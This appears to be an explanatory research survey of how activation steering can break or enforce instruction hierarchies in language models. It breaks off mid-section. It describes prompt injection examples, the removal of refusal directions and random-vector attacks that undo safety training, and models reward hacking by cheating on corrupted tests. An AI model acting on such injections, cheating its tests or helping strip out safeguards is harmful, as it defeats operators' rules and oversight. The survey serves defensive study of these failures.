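# Activation steering and instruction following: making language models disregard instructions, and how this is measured

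## How instructions are ranked and how activations are edited

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the weights learned in training stay the same. Researchers have used the technique to make models stop following an instruction that is still in the prompt. This matters for safety because developers such as OpenAI train their models to rank instructions by source, so that a company's rules for its chatbot override a customer's demands. Editing the activations may undo that ranking, or restore it where it has failed.

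Suppose a company's chatbot has a system prompt, the standing text that comes before every conversation. It forbids capital letters, but a user demands an answer in capitals. No reply can satisfy both instructions. *Control Illusion* (2025), a study of contradictory instructions, used very similar conflicts, including a rule that the whole response be in lowercase. Such formatting rules make good tests because neither outcome harms anyone and a few lines of code can check which instruction the model followed.

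### The ranking of instructions

The instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source, called the privileged instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, introduced the idea with an analogy from operating systems. A computer reserves kernel mode, its most powerful mode, for trusted code, but language models at the time in effect ran every instruction in kernel mode, including text from untrusted sources.

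Wallace and colleagues wanted models to follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranking ones ("aligned"). A model should ignore incompatible instructions ("misaligned") and carry on, or refuse if it cannot carry on. For example, a chatbot told to sell cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not obey a customer who tells it to forget its orders and sell a car for a dollar. In the capitals example, the ideal reply answers the user's question in lowercase.

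A later OpenAI team gave the rule a compact mathematical form. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, treat each source's instructions as a set of acceptable replies. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set that source i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any reply at all, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

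The system prompt comes first and limits the set to replies without capitals. If the user then asks for three sentences, the set shrinks to lowercase replies with three sentences. If the user asks for capitals, the intersection is empty and the request is ignored. Taken literally, the formula discards too much, since a user who writes "explain the tides, in capitals" would not get the explanation either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, avoids this by having the model judge each instruction separately.

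Companies rank instructions differently, and they don't all mean the same thing by "system". Guo and colleagues use the order system, developer, user, tool. In the *Model Spec*, "system" messages come from OpenAI and "developer" messages from whoever built the application. It places guidelines, which context alone can override, below the user, and puts tool outputs and quoted text at the bottom, with no authority. In Wallace and colleagues' original scheme, the application builder wrote the system message. Most steering research follows that older usage, and so does the capitals example. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which makes ten pairs of levels whose conflicts the model must get right.

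*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out a looser ranking for Anthropic's models. It places Anthropic above operators (the businesses that build on its models) and operators above users, but says this is "not a strict hierarchy", since users are entitled to certain things that operators cannot take away. Operators may, however, stop users from changing the language of the replies, and it seems they could do the same for a rule about capitals.

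### Why developers train it

Instructions are ranked because any text a model reads can influence what it does next. An email assistant has to read emails, and one of them may contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Such an instruction is a prompt injection, which is text in a user message, document or tool result meant to replace the instructions the model should follow.

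*IHEval* (2025) found no noticeable improvement from adding a paragraph to the prompt that told models to rank the system message above the user's message, and the user's message above earlier conversation and tool outputs. Developers instead train models to follow the ranking. For compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For incompatible instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

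Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the model's good replies. Each task consists of a privileged rule, a short program that checks the reply, and a blank. A second model fills the blank with the most disruptive message it can find, testing candidates on the current version of the model being trained. The rules are easy to follow ("You must include the word 'kiwi'", or output only valid JSON), so that failures can be attributed to the conflict rather than to the difficulty of the task. With this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses code differently, running a program for each of two text-processing instructions and using the two outputs as a preference pair for training.

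Models may still fail to follow this ranking. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

An instruction can lose its effect while its words remain in the prompt, and explaining how requires following the text through the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the stages. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes the result for each token separately. An activation is the vector the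 model has computed for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write it as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, the final vector for a token is

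h(final) = h(start) + everything the attention steps added + everything the MLPs added.

When the chatbot writes the first word of its reply, the rule against capitals can affect that word only through what the attention steps have carried from the system prompt into this sum. An outsider with access to the model's activations can also change the sum directly. A vector added at a middle layer stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it, and every later layer computes its contribution from the altered sum.

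The interference can be selective because of an empirical regularity, the linear representation hypothesis. Many features that people can name, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in activation space, and the further an activation extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. Braun judges the strong claim, that all features work this way, almost certainly false, and the weak claim, that some do over a useful range, well supported. Steering needs only the weak claim, but that claim must hold for the particular behaviour being steered. Whether it holds for instruction following is an open question at this stage.

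### Addition and ablation

Let h be an activation and v a direction. Addition replaces h by

h + αv,

where α is the steering factor, a number that sets how strongly the edit acts and with which sign. A positive α strengthens whatever v stands for and a negative α weakens it. Directional ablation replaces h by

h − (h·v)v,

where v has length one and h·v, the dot product, measures how far h extends along v. Ablation takes away exactly that part and leaves the rest.

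Two coordinates are enough to show the difference, though real activations often have more than a thousand. Suppose the first coordinate represents how strongly the rule against capitals is present, and the second everything else, with h = (3,1), v = (1,0) and α = −2.

- Addition gives (3,1) − 2(1,0) = (1,1). The rule is weaker but still there.
- For ablation, h·v = 3, so the result is (3,1) − 3(1,0) = (0,1). The rule is gone.

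Both edits leave the second coordinate unchanged. If the rule was never present, as in the activation (0,1), ablation changes nothing, but addition with the same α gives (−2,1), a value the model may seldom or never produce by itself. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, which someone has to choose. Ablation removes whatever component each activation has along v, but it can only bring that component to zero. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an intermediate variant while training its vectors, a one-sided ablation that removes the component along v only when h·v is positive. This would turn (3,1) into (0,1) and leave (−3,1) unchanged.

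The two coordinates in the toy example are independent, but directions in a real model often overlap, so an edit along one also shifts the others. If the direction for "no capitals" overlaps with the one for "informal tone", removing the first will make the chatbot somewhat more formal.

### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to average the activations on prompts that contain the rule, then subtract the average on matching prompts that do not. If the averages are (2.5,1) and (0.5,1), the difference is (2,0), and dividing by its length gives v = (1,0). Subtracting cancels what the two sets have in common, but the vector also picks up any other difference between them. If the prompts with the rule are also longer, for example, the vector will partly represent prompt length.

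The other way to obtain the vector v is to train it. The model's weights stay frozen, and an optimiser adjusts the entries of v until the edit has the desired effect on the output. Wu and colleagues use pairs of responses to the same request, one containing a feature and one without it. They train the vector so that adding it makes the response with the feature more likely than the other, and projecting it out does the reverse.

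Opinions differ on which method is better. *DISCO* (2025) cites earlier findings that difference in means was the most effective choice, ahead of directions from a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations). But Wu and colleagues' trained vector scored 0.756 out of 2 at one layer on a test of adding concepts to the replies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with public weights. Difference in means scored 0.297 in an earlier run of the same benchmark. A weak result from a difference-in-means vector may therefore be due more to how the vector was made than to the model.

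### Who can make such edits

Security researchers classify attackers by how much of a system they can access. *SoK*, a survey of prompt security by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), calls access black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, gray-box if some limited signal such as token probabilities is also available, and white-box if the internals are open. Steering requires white-box access because the person must be able to both read and change the activations.

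Anyone who runs an open-weights model on their own hardware has this access. So does a host, a company that runs a model on its servers and sells the use of it. A host can edit activations between receiving the prompt and sending the reply, and its customers see only text. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible benign use, in which a provider steers the model towards detailed reasoning while it analyses a coding problem and towards friendliness when it asks the user for clarification.

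A less obvious case is the supplier of a modified model, who can ship code that performs the edit at run time or build a similar change into the weights. Always adding the same αv to a layer's output is equivalent to changing its bias, a constant the layer already adds, so the edit can be stored in the weights file. Strictly, this is no longer activation steering because the weights have changed, but the effect is the same for the company that installs the model.

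Ordinary users of a chat product or a paid interface cannot do any of this, and neither can a stranger whose web page the model reads. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), assumes an attacker with the same limits, who can only put text into the user's message (direct injection) or into a document, email or tool result (indirect injection).

### Three things that are easily confused

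Steering suppresses an instruction by editing the model's activations, while the prompt stays the same. For example, if a system prompt forbids capital letters and no other message disputes the rule, a steered model may still write in capitals because the edit has weakened or removed its internal representation of the rule.

An instruction-following attack consists of text in which the user tells the model to disregard its system prompt. When the attack works, it is because the model is good at following instructions. Wu and colleagues, who use the term, built such attacks to test their defences. The attack is a form of direct prompt injection, but it need not be a jailbreak, which Damianakis and Psounis define as an attack on a model's own safety training. For example, a demand for capital letters breaks the application's rule but does not attack the model's safety training.

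The defender chooses whether to prepend or append the system prompt. A prepended system prompt comes before the user's message, which is the usual position. An appended one comes after it, so that the defender's instructions come last. Wu and colleagues appended the system prompt to strengthen the text-based defence.

The word "suppression" is also confusing. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the steering vector suppresses a feature of the output, not an instruction in the prompt. In the present example, their edit would push the model away from capital letters while a hostile user demanded them. Steering would then serve as a defense, in place of the system prompt.

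### One edit, two uses

Adding or ablating a direction takes no account of an instruction's rank, so whether the edit breaks the hierarchy or enforces it depends on which instruction it suppresses. If the system prompt forbids capitals and the user demands them, subtracting the direction that represents the system prompt's rule makes the model follow the user, even though the system prompt ranks higher. Subtracting the direction that represents the user's demand makes the model follow the system prompt, as it should.

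Zeng and colleagues used one method both to strengthen and to weaken obedience to the higher-ranked instruction. Their edit rescales how much each stretch of the prompt contributes to the attention steps, turning one instruction up and the conflicting one down, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. When they turned the system prompt up and the user's instruction down, the share of replies in which Llama-3.1-8B (an open-weight model from Meta) obeyed the system prompt's formatting rule rose from 6.8% to 83.5% in the simplest setting. They then put both rules in the user's message and attributed one to someone senior, such as a chief executive, and the other to someone junior, such as an intern. Reversing the edit to turn the senior rule down reduced obedience to it from 42.1% to 14.9%. This second experiment doesn't directly test whether the edit can break a trained hierarchy,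 because seniority mentioned in a user's message is not the same as the formal rank of a system prompt.

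## The view that steering shows trained obedience is easy to remove

Suppose a developer has trained a model to put its system prompt first, and the model has followed a system prompt rule against capital letters through every hostile message the testers tried. Someone then subtracts a vector from the model's activations, and it writes in capitals with the rule still in its prompt. On one view of such results, the training never made the model's obedience robust. The model behaved well on the prompts it was likely to meet, but that behaviour depended on something internal that subtracting a vector can remove.

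The worry also applies when people can only prompt the model. A prompt can affect the reply only through the activations, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. If a slight internal shift is enough to make the model break a rule, an untested prompt might produce a similar shift. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that the worst behaviour found by searching over prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They compare testing a model to testing a building, which engineers design to carry several times the load they expect.

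In their experiments on unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), Llama-3-8B scored 70% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge before unlearning and 26% after one of the better methods. The best of five attacks on the prompt raised the score only to 28%, while the best of six attacks on the weights or activations raised it to 66%. Someone testing only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But fine-tuning was especially effective among the six, so the result is better evidence of what prompt tests can miss than of what steering can do.

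Steering supports the argument only if a small edit removes the rule without damaging the rest of the model, because a large enough disturbance will break any behaviour. For the same reason, it is also important to compare the chosen vector with a random one of the same length.

### The refusal direction

Most of the evidence concerns refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. In an early example, *Trojan Activation Attack*, first posted in 2023, Wang and Shu (2024) asked whether someone who could run an open model but could not afford to retrain it could undo its training at run time. The attacker would then publish the altered model or sell access to it. Users would see nothing odd in their prompts because the attack does not change them.

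Wang and Shu ran their main tests on two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Vicuna. On harmful requests in plain form, steering cut Vicuna's refusals from 82% to 2% and Llama-2's from 76% to 48%. Truthfulness changed much less, with the share of answers that were both true and informative falling by about 11 points on average.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Wang and Shu detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, and they acknowledge that some of the replies that got through had little practical use. The strongest prompt attack they tested left Llama-2 refusing only 16% of requests, a lower rate than steering achieved. They report no comparison with random vectors, so it is hard to know how much of the drop in refusals depended on the direction they found.

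*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported a stronger result in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers looked for a single direction that could both suppress and induce refusal, computed as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating it in Llama-3-8B reduced the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

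The two-way test matters because general damage could explain why a model stops refusing, but it could hardly explain why a model refuses to discuss yoga. Arditi and colleagues also found that the edit lowered scores on most general benchmarks by less than one point on average, but Qwen 7B lost about six points on school mathematics, and every model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs under $5 of computing. They also warn that the finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that each of their measures of coherence is flawed.

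Later work has reproduced the basic effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, in all twelve models tested, ablating the model's own refusal direction doubled its vulnerability to plain harmful requests.

The ease of removing refusal does not clearly show that the training was shallow. Every behaviour depends on some computation inside the model, so removing that computation removes the behaviour. If a similar edit removed a model's French, few people would conclude that its grasp of French had been superficial. Arditi and colleagues established that refusal is separable from most other abilities, which is not quite the same as being weakly trained.

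Coalson and Hong (2026) partly answer this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They found that removing a single direction disabled refusal in all four models they examined, even though earlier studies had found several internal features that encode refusal, which should have provided some redundancy. They call this design "fail-open", like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. They then trained models in rounds. In each round they found a direction the model needed for refusing, removed it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. The resulting models had several refusal directions that worked independently, and six kinds of prompt attack succeeded against them 1.6% of the time on average.

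This provides the comparison that the argument from fragility depends on. If training can build redundancy into refusal, and ordinary training did not, then the fragility comes from the training and not just from neural networks in general. However, the 1.6% measures the models' resistance to prompts, not to new edits of their activations.

### Random and harmless directions

Arditi and colleagues picked their direction for its effect on refusal. Two studies from 2025 asked how much that choice matters.

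Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors to the activations of 12 open models, one layer at a time, while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. They report two success rates for each model. The first counts a request as a success if the edit worked at any layer, and was 96% for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 89% for that of Qwen-2.5-7B. The second counts only edits at the most vulnerable layer, and was 41% for Llama and 45% for Qwen.

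The second figure is the more informative one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the first figure gives every request 32 chances to fail. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the share of requests broken at least once would be

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97.

This is only an illustration, because real attempts at neighbouring layers overlap, but it shows that an edit that usually fails can still produce a rate of 96%. Chance also affects the rate, which at the same model's most vulnerable layer ranged from 42% to 65% over three random draws. Vectors optimised for the purpose did better than random ones, reaching 82% on the Llama model and 74% on the Qwen model. Gu and colleagues' judge model agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of replies, so these percentages are not very precise.

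Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes what models say without reorganising much inside them. Their evidence is that the edits make a model's original, safe reply less probable. But almost any disturbance would make the original reply less probable, safe or not, so this measure cannot distinguish the loss of a safety rule from general disruption.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) asked whether legitimate uses of steering, such as adjusting a chatbot's style, weaken refusal by accident. They tried 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with requests it would otherwise have refused 17% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 10% of the time. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so they did not inflate these figures.

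They also tried 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, most of which correspond to a nameable concept. Llama-3.1-8B complied 11% of the time when steered with these directions. The most effective one, labeled "brand identity", made the model comply with 49 of the 100 requests. In a matched comparison on a single request, such directions raised compliance only 2 to 4 points more than random ones did. Much of the effect therefore seems not to depend on what the vector represents.

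A vector that the team built from random directions raised compliance considerably more, about fourfold on average across models and to 50% on Llama-3-70B, although it lowered compliance on Qwen2.5-32B. The team also reproduced the "brand identity" failure on two requests through a public service that lets customers steer Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer could encounter it without handling the model's weights. Other studies, including *Steering Externalities* (2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), found that harmless steering also makes prompt attacks more likely to succeed.

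### How small the edits are

The argument from fragility is about small edits, but the random edits in these experiments were large. Gu and colleagues call their perturbations minor, but they matched each one to the mean and spread of the activation it was added to, which makes the two vectors equally long. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding one of equal length turns the activation by roughly 45 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors of comparable length or longer. These experiments therefore show that refusal breaks under heavy noise, although the models, a little surprisingly, still wrote coherent sentences.

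Effective steering may generally need large vectors. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with the natural changes in a model's activations when its task changes. Vectors the size of those natural changes had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in one model and 26 times as long in another. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards values the model normally produces, so an edit must be large enough to move the activation into a different region. If that is right, models are already fairly robust to small edits.

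Ablation of the refusal direction is the best evidence for this view, because it disables refusal while changing little else. Arditi and colleagues measured how well Llama-3-8B predicted ordinary web text before and after each edit. The model's loss (lower is better) rose from 2.348 to 2.362 under ablation, and to 2.469 when they instead subtracted the refusal vector at every token. The random-direction studies are weaker evidence than their headline numbers make them seem.

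### From refusing requests to obeying a system prompt

These studies mostly test refusal, a disposition that training has put into the weights. The claim about instruction hierarchies is that an edit can make a model drop a rule written in its prompt. Refusing a request and following such a rule may well depend on different mechanisms. Refusal responds to the content of a request and tends to begin with one of a few stock phrases. A system prompt can contain any rule, and the model has to carry that rule from the prompt to each word of the reply and rank it above what the user wants.

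Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the models' weights and tested them on 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. Llama-2's default prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's contains only a statement that the model is a helpful assistant.

| Model with refusal direction removed | Attack success with default system prompt | Attack success without it |
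|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

After the edit removed its trained refusal, Llama-2 still largely obeyed the safety rule in its system prompt. Arditi and colleagues speculate that the edit disables refusal but leaves instruction following intact. A long safety prompt might work in some other way, but the Qwen results fit their explanation, since a system prompt with no safety rule gave no protection. Some harmful requests still succeeded on the edited Llama-2 despite the rule, whereas none succeeded on the unedited 7B model with the same prompt.

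In the experiment closest to the case at issue, an edit that removed one trained behaviour left the model following its system prompt most of the time. This counts against inferring from the refusal results that obedience in general is easy to remove. It doesn't show that system-prompt obedience is robust, because nobody was trying to remove it. There could be a separate direction for obeying the system prompt, one for each rule, or nothing so simple, and the refusal results can't show which.

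Some of the findings about refusal also apply to instruction following. Whatever the rule, tests that vary only the prompt give a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. The refusal direction also shows that an important trained behaviour can depend on one direction in models of many sizes, so it would be unwise to assume that an instruction hierarchy does not. The noise results are only suggestive, because Korznikov and colleagues counted how often a random vector led to harmful compliance, but not how often it led a model to break a formatting rule. If random vectors also made models break formatting rules 10 or 17% of the time, the cause would probably be general disturbance rather than a special weakness in obedience.

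A direct test could use the capitals example on a model trained on the hierarchy. The experimenter would apply the edit, then a random edit of the same length, and check each time whether the model still followed the rule. The model would also have to keep answering the question and following the user's compatible instructions, since otherwise the edit might have made it worse at everything. Zeng and colleagues' experiment with executives and interns is closer to this test than the refusal studies are.

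### Testing and training against internal edits

People who hold this view want developers to test models by disturbing their internals as well as by giving them hostile prompts. Che and colleagues note that Meta's safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no attacks on weights or activations, although anyone who downloaded the models could carry them out. They also found that when such attacks succeeded more often on unlearned models, held-out prompt attacks tended to as well, which would make internal tests useful even for models whose weights stay private. However, the cautious estimates of prompt attacks' success came from fine-tuning, and the tests measured recall of biology, so there is still little evidence that steering can predict failures of obedience. Critics of the view add that anyone with white-box access could retrain the model instead of steering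 it.

*Steering Externalities* recommends that companies that steer their own products test the steered model in safety audits before deployment, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest automated checks on each vector. Such checks would be hard because, in their experiments, a direction that made the model comply with one harmful request usually failed on others, even within the same category of harm. A vector could therefore pass a long list of tests and still be dangerous on a request outside the list. Wang and Shu suggest a narrower check that is easier to carry out, which is to confirm that a model contains no extra files that could inject a vector.

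The other demand is for training that makes models resist steering. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models to keep giving safe replies while random vectors disturbed their most fragile layers, then blended the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to limit any loss of ability. At the most vulnerable layer, the success rate of random vectors fell from 60% to 28% for the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B and from 36% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on school mathematics dropped by one to four points in all three. Both the training and the test used random vectors, so the improvement may not extend to an attacker who chooses the direction.

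*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that randomly removes the refusal direction during training. Llama-3-8B stayed vulnerable when the direction was removed too rarely, and began refusing harmless requests when it was removed too often. *INSEP* (2026) proposes another defence, which would make the refusal direction harder to separate from the rest of the model.

All of these remedies protect refusal. To protect an instruction hierarchy in the same way, developers would train the model on conflicts like those of Guo and colleagues while disturbing its activations. They would have to search for the most disruptive edit to the activations as well as the most disruptive message. The over-refusal problem would probably return in another form, because a model trained to follow its system prompt under any disturbance might start ignoring user requests that are compatible with that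 prompt.

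## The view that steering can defend an instruction hierarchy

A system prompt and a message telling the model to ignore it both reach the model as text through the same channel, and the model has to work out which to follow. People who see steering as a defence start from this weakness. The operator who hosts a model can also edit its activations, which a user cannot do by typing. Suppose the operator of the chatbot that must avoid capital letters used an edit to weaken the user's demand for them. The user could repeat the demand or claim to be the chief executive, but the edit would not be a piece of text that the user could contradict.

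Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue similarly in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that override instructions in a prompt have "no direct access" to an injected vector. The text still has an indirect influence, because an edited activation combines what the model computed from the text with what the operator added. If the operator subtracts 2 from the coordinate that represents the user's demand, a message that raised the same coordinate by 2 would cancel the edit. Only some of the researchers who propose these defences have tested whether anyone can write such a message.

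### Text overrides against prompts and vectors

Two papers from autumn 2026 show how easily added text can cancel a rule given in a prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, programming problems with corrupted tests that only a cheating program could pass. The model cheated in 27% of runs. Adding a list of principles against cheating to the end of the system prompt reduced this to 2%. When the researchers also added a sentence to the user's message saying that any rule that stopped the tests from passing did not apply, most of the improvement disappeared.

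Steering also reduced the cheating. One of their edits generalises the one-sided ablation described earlier. It replaces h by

h − max(0, h·v − τ)v,

so it acts only when the activation extends further than a threshold τ along the "cheating" direction v. In eight of the steering settings they tried, some with this edit and some with plain addition, the model cheated in none of 60 runs. It solved between 65% and 82% of the uncorrupted problems in those settings, against 75% without steering, and most of that spread could be chance. But Meek and colleagues did not run the steered model with the hostile sentence in its prompt. They argue that steering would survive it better than the system prompt did. That is plausible, but their experiment measured only the failure of the prompt.

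Ngo and Chattopadhyay compared prompting and steering under an override. To stop competitors from training cheap copies of a model on its answers, they steer the model into distracting styles, such as dense jargon, when a customer looks suspicious. They tested this on Google's Gemma-3-12B, using an instruction to avoid jargon and write in plain English as the override. It restored plain answers when the jargon came from a prompt, but the jargon persisted when it came from a steering vector.

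This comparison rests on a single printed example, with no success rate. The prompted reply works out a babysitter's pay, while the steered one discusses buying a wallet in very ornate language, with no calculation in the part printed. Either the steered model strayed from the problem or the two replies answer different problems. The override was itself a system prompt, so the vector made the model disregard its highest-ranking instruction. Ngo and Chattopadhyay regard this as a defence because the provider controls the vector. Wu and colleagues test the same idea on a larger scale by comparing trained suppression vectors with system prompts under attack.

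### Finding where the user's instruction dominates

Neither of those edits targets a particular instruction from the user. An earlier steering vector, meant to settle conflicts between system and user instructions, strengthened obedience to either one, which suggests that an edit has to treat the two separately. V-Steer, an edit by Zeng and colleagues, treats them separately.

V-Steer works inside the attention steps, each of which consists of many units called heads that run in parallel. For every token in the prompt, a head computes a value vector, which holds the information the head could pass on, and an attention weight, which sets how much of that information it passes on. The weights across all tokens add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. A fixed matrix W converts this output into a vector that is added to the residual stream.

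The model first reads the whole prompt and stores the value vectors in a cache, so that it need not recompute them for each new word. V-Steer then looks at the first token the model is about to write. The model scores that token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector r that belongs to the token. Because the final activation is a sum, the score can also be broken up into a sum. The part that reaches it directly from prompt token t through one head is

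aₜ (r · Wvₜ),

where aₜ is the attention weight and vₜ the value vector. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution.

Suppose the chatbot is about to begin its reply with "TIDES". For each head, V-Steer adds up how much the words of the system prompt's rule contribute to the score of "TIDES", and does the same for the words of the user's demand. If the rule contributes 0.5 and the demand 2.0, V-Steer selects that head because the demand dominates. In the selected heads, it multiplies the rule's value vectors by 3.5 and the demand's by 0.25. The model then writes its whole reply from the altered cache.

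The attribution leaves out indirect effects, such as a head changing what a later layer computes, but this seems to matter little in practice. When Zeng and colleagues selected heads with a measure that includes indirect effects but needs more compute, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt 83.8% of the time, against 83.5% with the simpler measure. The choice of heads does matter. Editing a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and editing only the heads that V-Steer had not selected gave 5.4%, below the unedited model's 6.8%. Editing every head worked as well as editing the selected ones, but it made degenerate, repetitive replies 14 times as common, though they were still only 0.29% of all replies.

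### Why scaling values resembles scaling attention

Earlier methods changed the attention weights themselves. Because the weights must add up to one, changing any of them affects the others. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.1 to the system prompt's rule, 0.6 to the user's demand and 0.3 to everything else, including the question about tides. Multiplying the first by 3.5 and the second by 0.25 gives 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, which add up to 0.80. Dividing each by 0.80 so that they add up to one again gives about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The third weight has risen from 0.30 to 0.38, even though only the first two were multiplied.

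V-Steer multiplies the value vector by a factor m and leaves the weight alone. Since

a(mv) = (am)v,

the head's output is the same as if its weights had become 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 without the final division. The question about tides contributes exactly what it did before. The effective weights no longer add up to one, however, so the head's total output may grow or shrink.

V-Steer is also faster than editing attention weights. Fast attention software avoids storing the full table of these weights, so a method that edits them must use slower software. In Zeng and colleagues' measurements, editing attention made Llama-3.1-8B 2.4 times slower per token, while V-Steer slowed it by about 1%. Editing attention also restored less obedience than V-Steer, reaching 58% to 79% on the same conflicts.

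### What V-Steer restored and what it cost

The rise from 6.8% to 83.5% on Llama-3.1-8B was typical of the formatting conflicts. The 70-billion-parameter version rose from 4.9% to 92.0% in its best setting. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised it only to 31.7%. Zeng and colleagues found that this sentence barely changed which heads the user's instruction dominated, and they think this is why emphasis helps so little.

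The gains were less even on IHEval, which covers more kinds of conflict. V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with formatting rules in single-turn conversations from 14.5% to 77.1%, and its average over nine categories from 11.3% to 38.3%. The average reached 47.6% when the prompt also explained the ranking, compared with 46.5% for a training method called HieraCRO. The unedited model scored 55.6% when the sources agreed. V-Steer alone scored zero on instructions injected into tool outputs, as did the unedited model. It helped mostly in conflicts between the system prompt and the user.

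An always-on defence also must not degrade harmless conversations. When instructions from different sources agreed, V-Steer lowered the IHEval average by 2.0 points, with losses of about 8 points in the two safety categories. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a version that suppressed the entire user message lowered the score by 8.5 points, which is unsurprising because the message contained the question. Suppressing the message by a quarter instead of three quarters reduced the loss to 1.9 points, and obedience to the system prompt in conflicts was then 60.6%.

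In the experiment with executives and interns, the reversed edit weakened the senior rule on Qwen2.5-7B as well as on Llama-3.1-8B, cutting obedience to it from 34.2% to 7.8%. These figures measure only obedience to the senior rule, not how often the model obeyed the junior one instead. In either direction, whoever labels the two stretches of text decides which one loses influence.

Zeng and colleagues did not test V-Steer against users who knew about it and wrote messages to defeat it. Such a user might try to mislead the selection of heads, which depends on a single token, though this might gain little because editing all the heads restores obedience about as well. The 83.5% therefore shows that V-Steer corrects the model's ordinary mistakes about rank, but is weaker evidence of what would happen under attack.

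### Boosting attention to an instruction

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstABoost, a simpler method that needs only one of the two instructions. It adds a constant B to the attention scores of that instruction's tokens in every head and layer. This multiplies the tokens' attention weights by eᴮ before the model rescales all the weights to add up to one.

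They justify the method with a simplified model of attention as a competition between if-then rules. Some of the rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the prompt. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at a given step, boosting means that competing text must push harder to override the instruction, by a factor of about

(m eᴮ + k) / (m + k).

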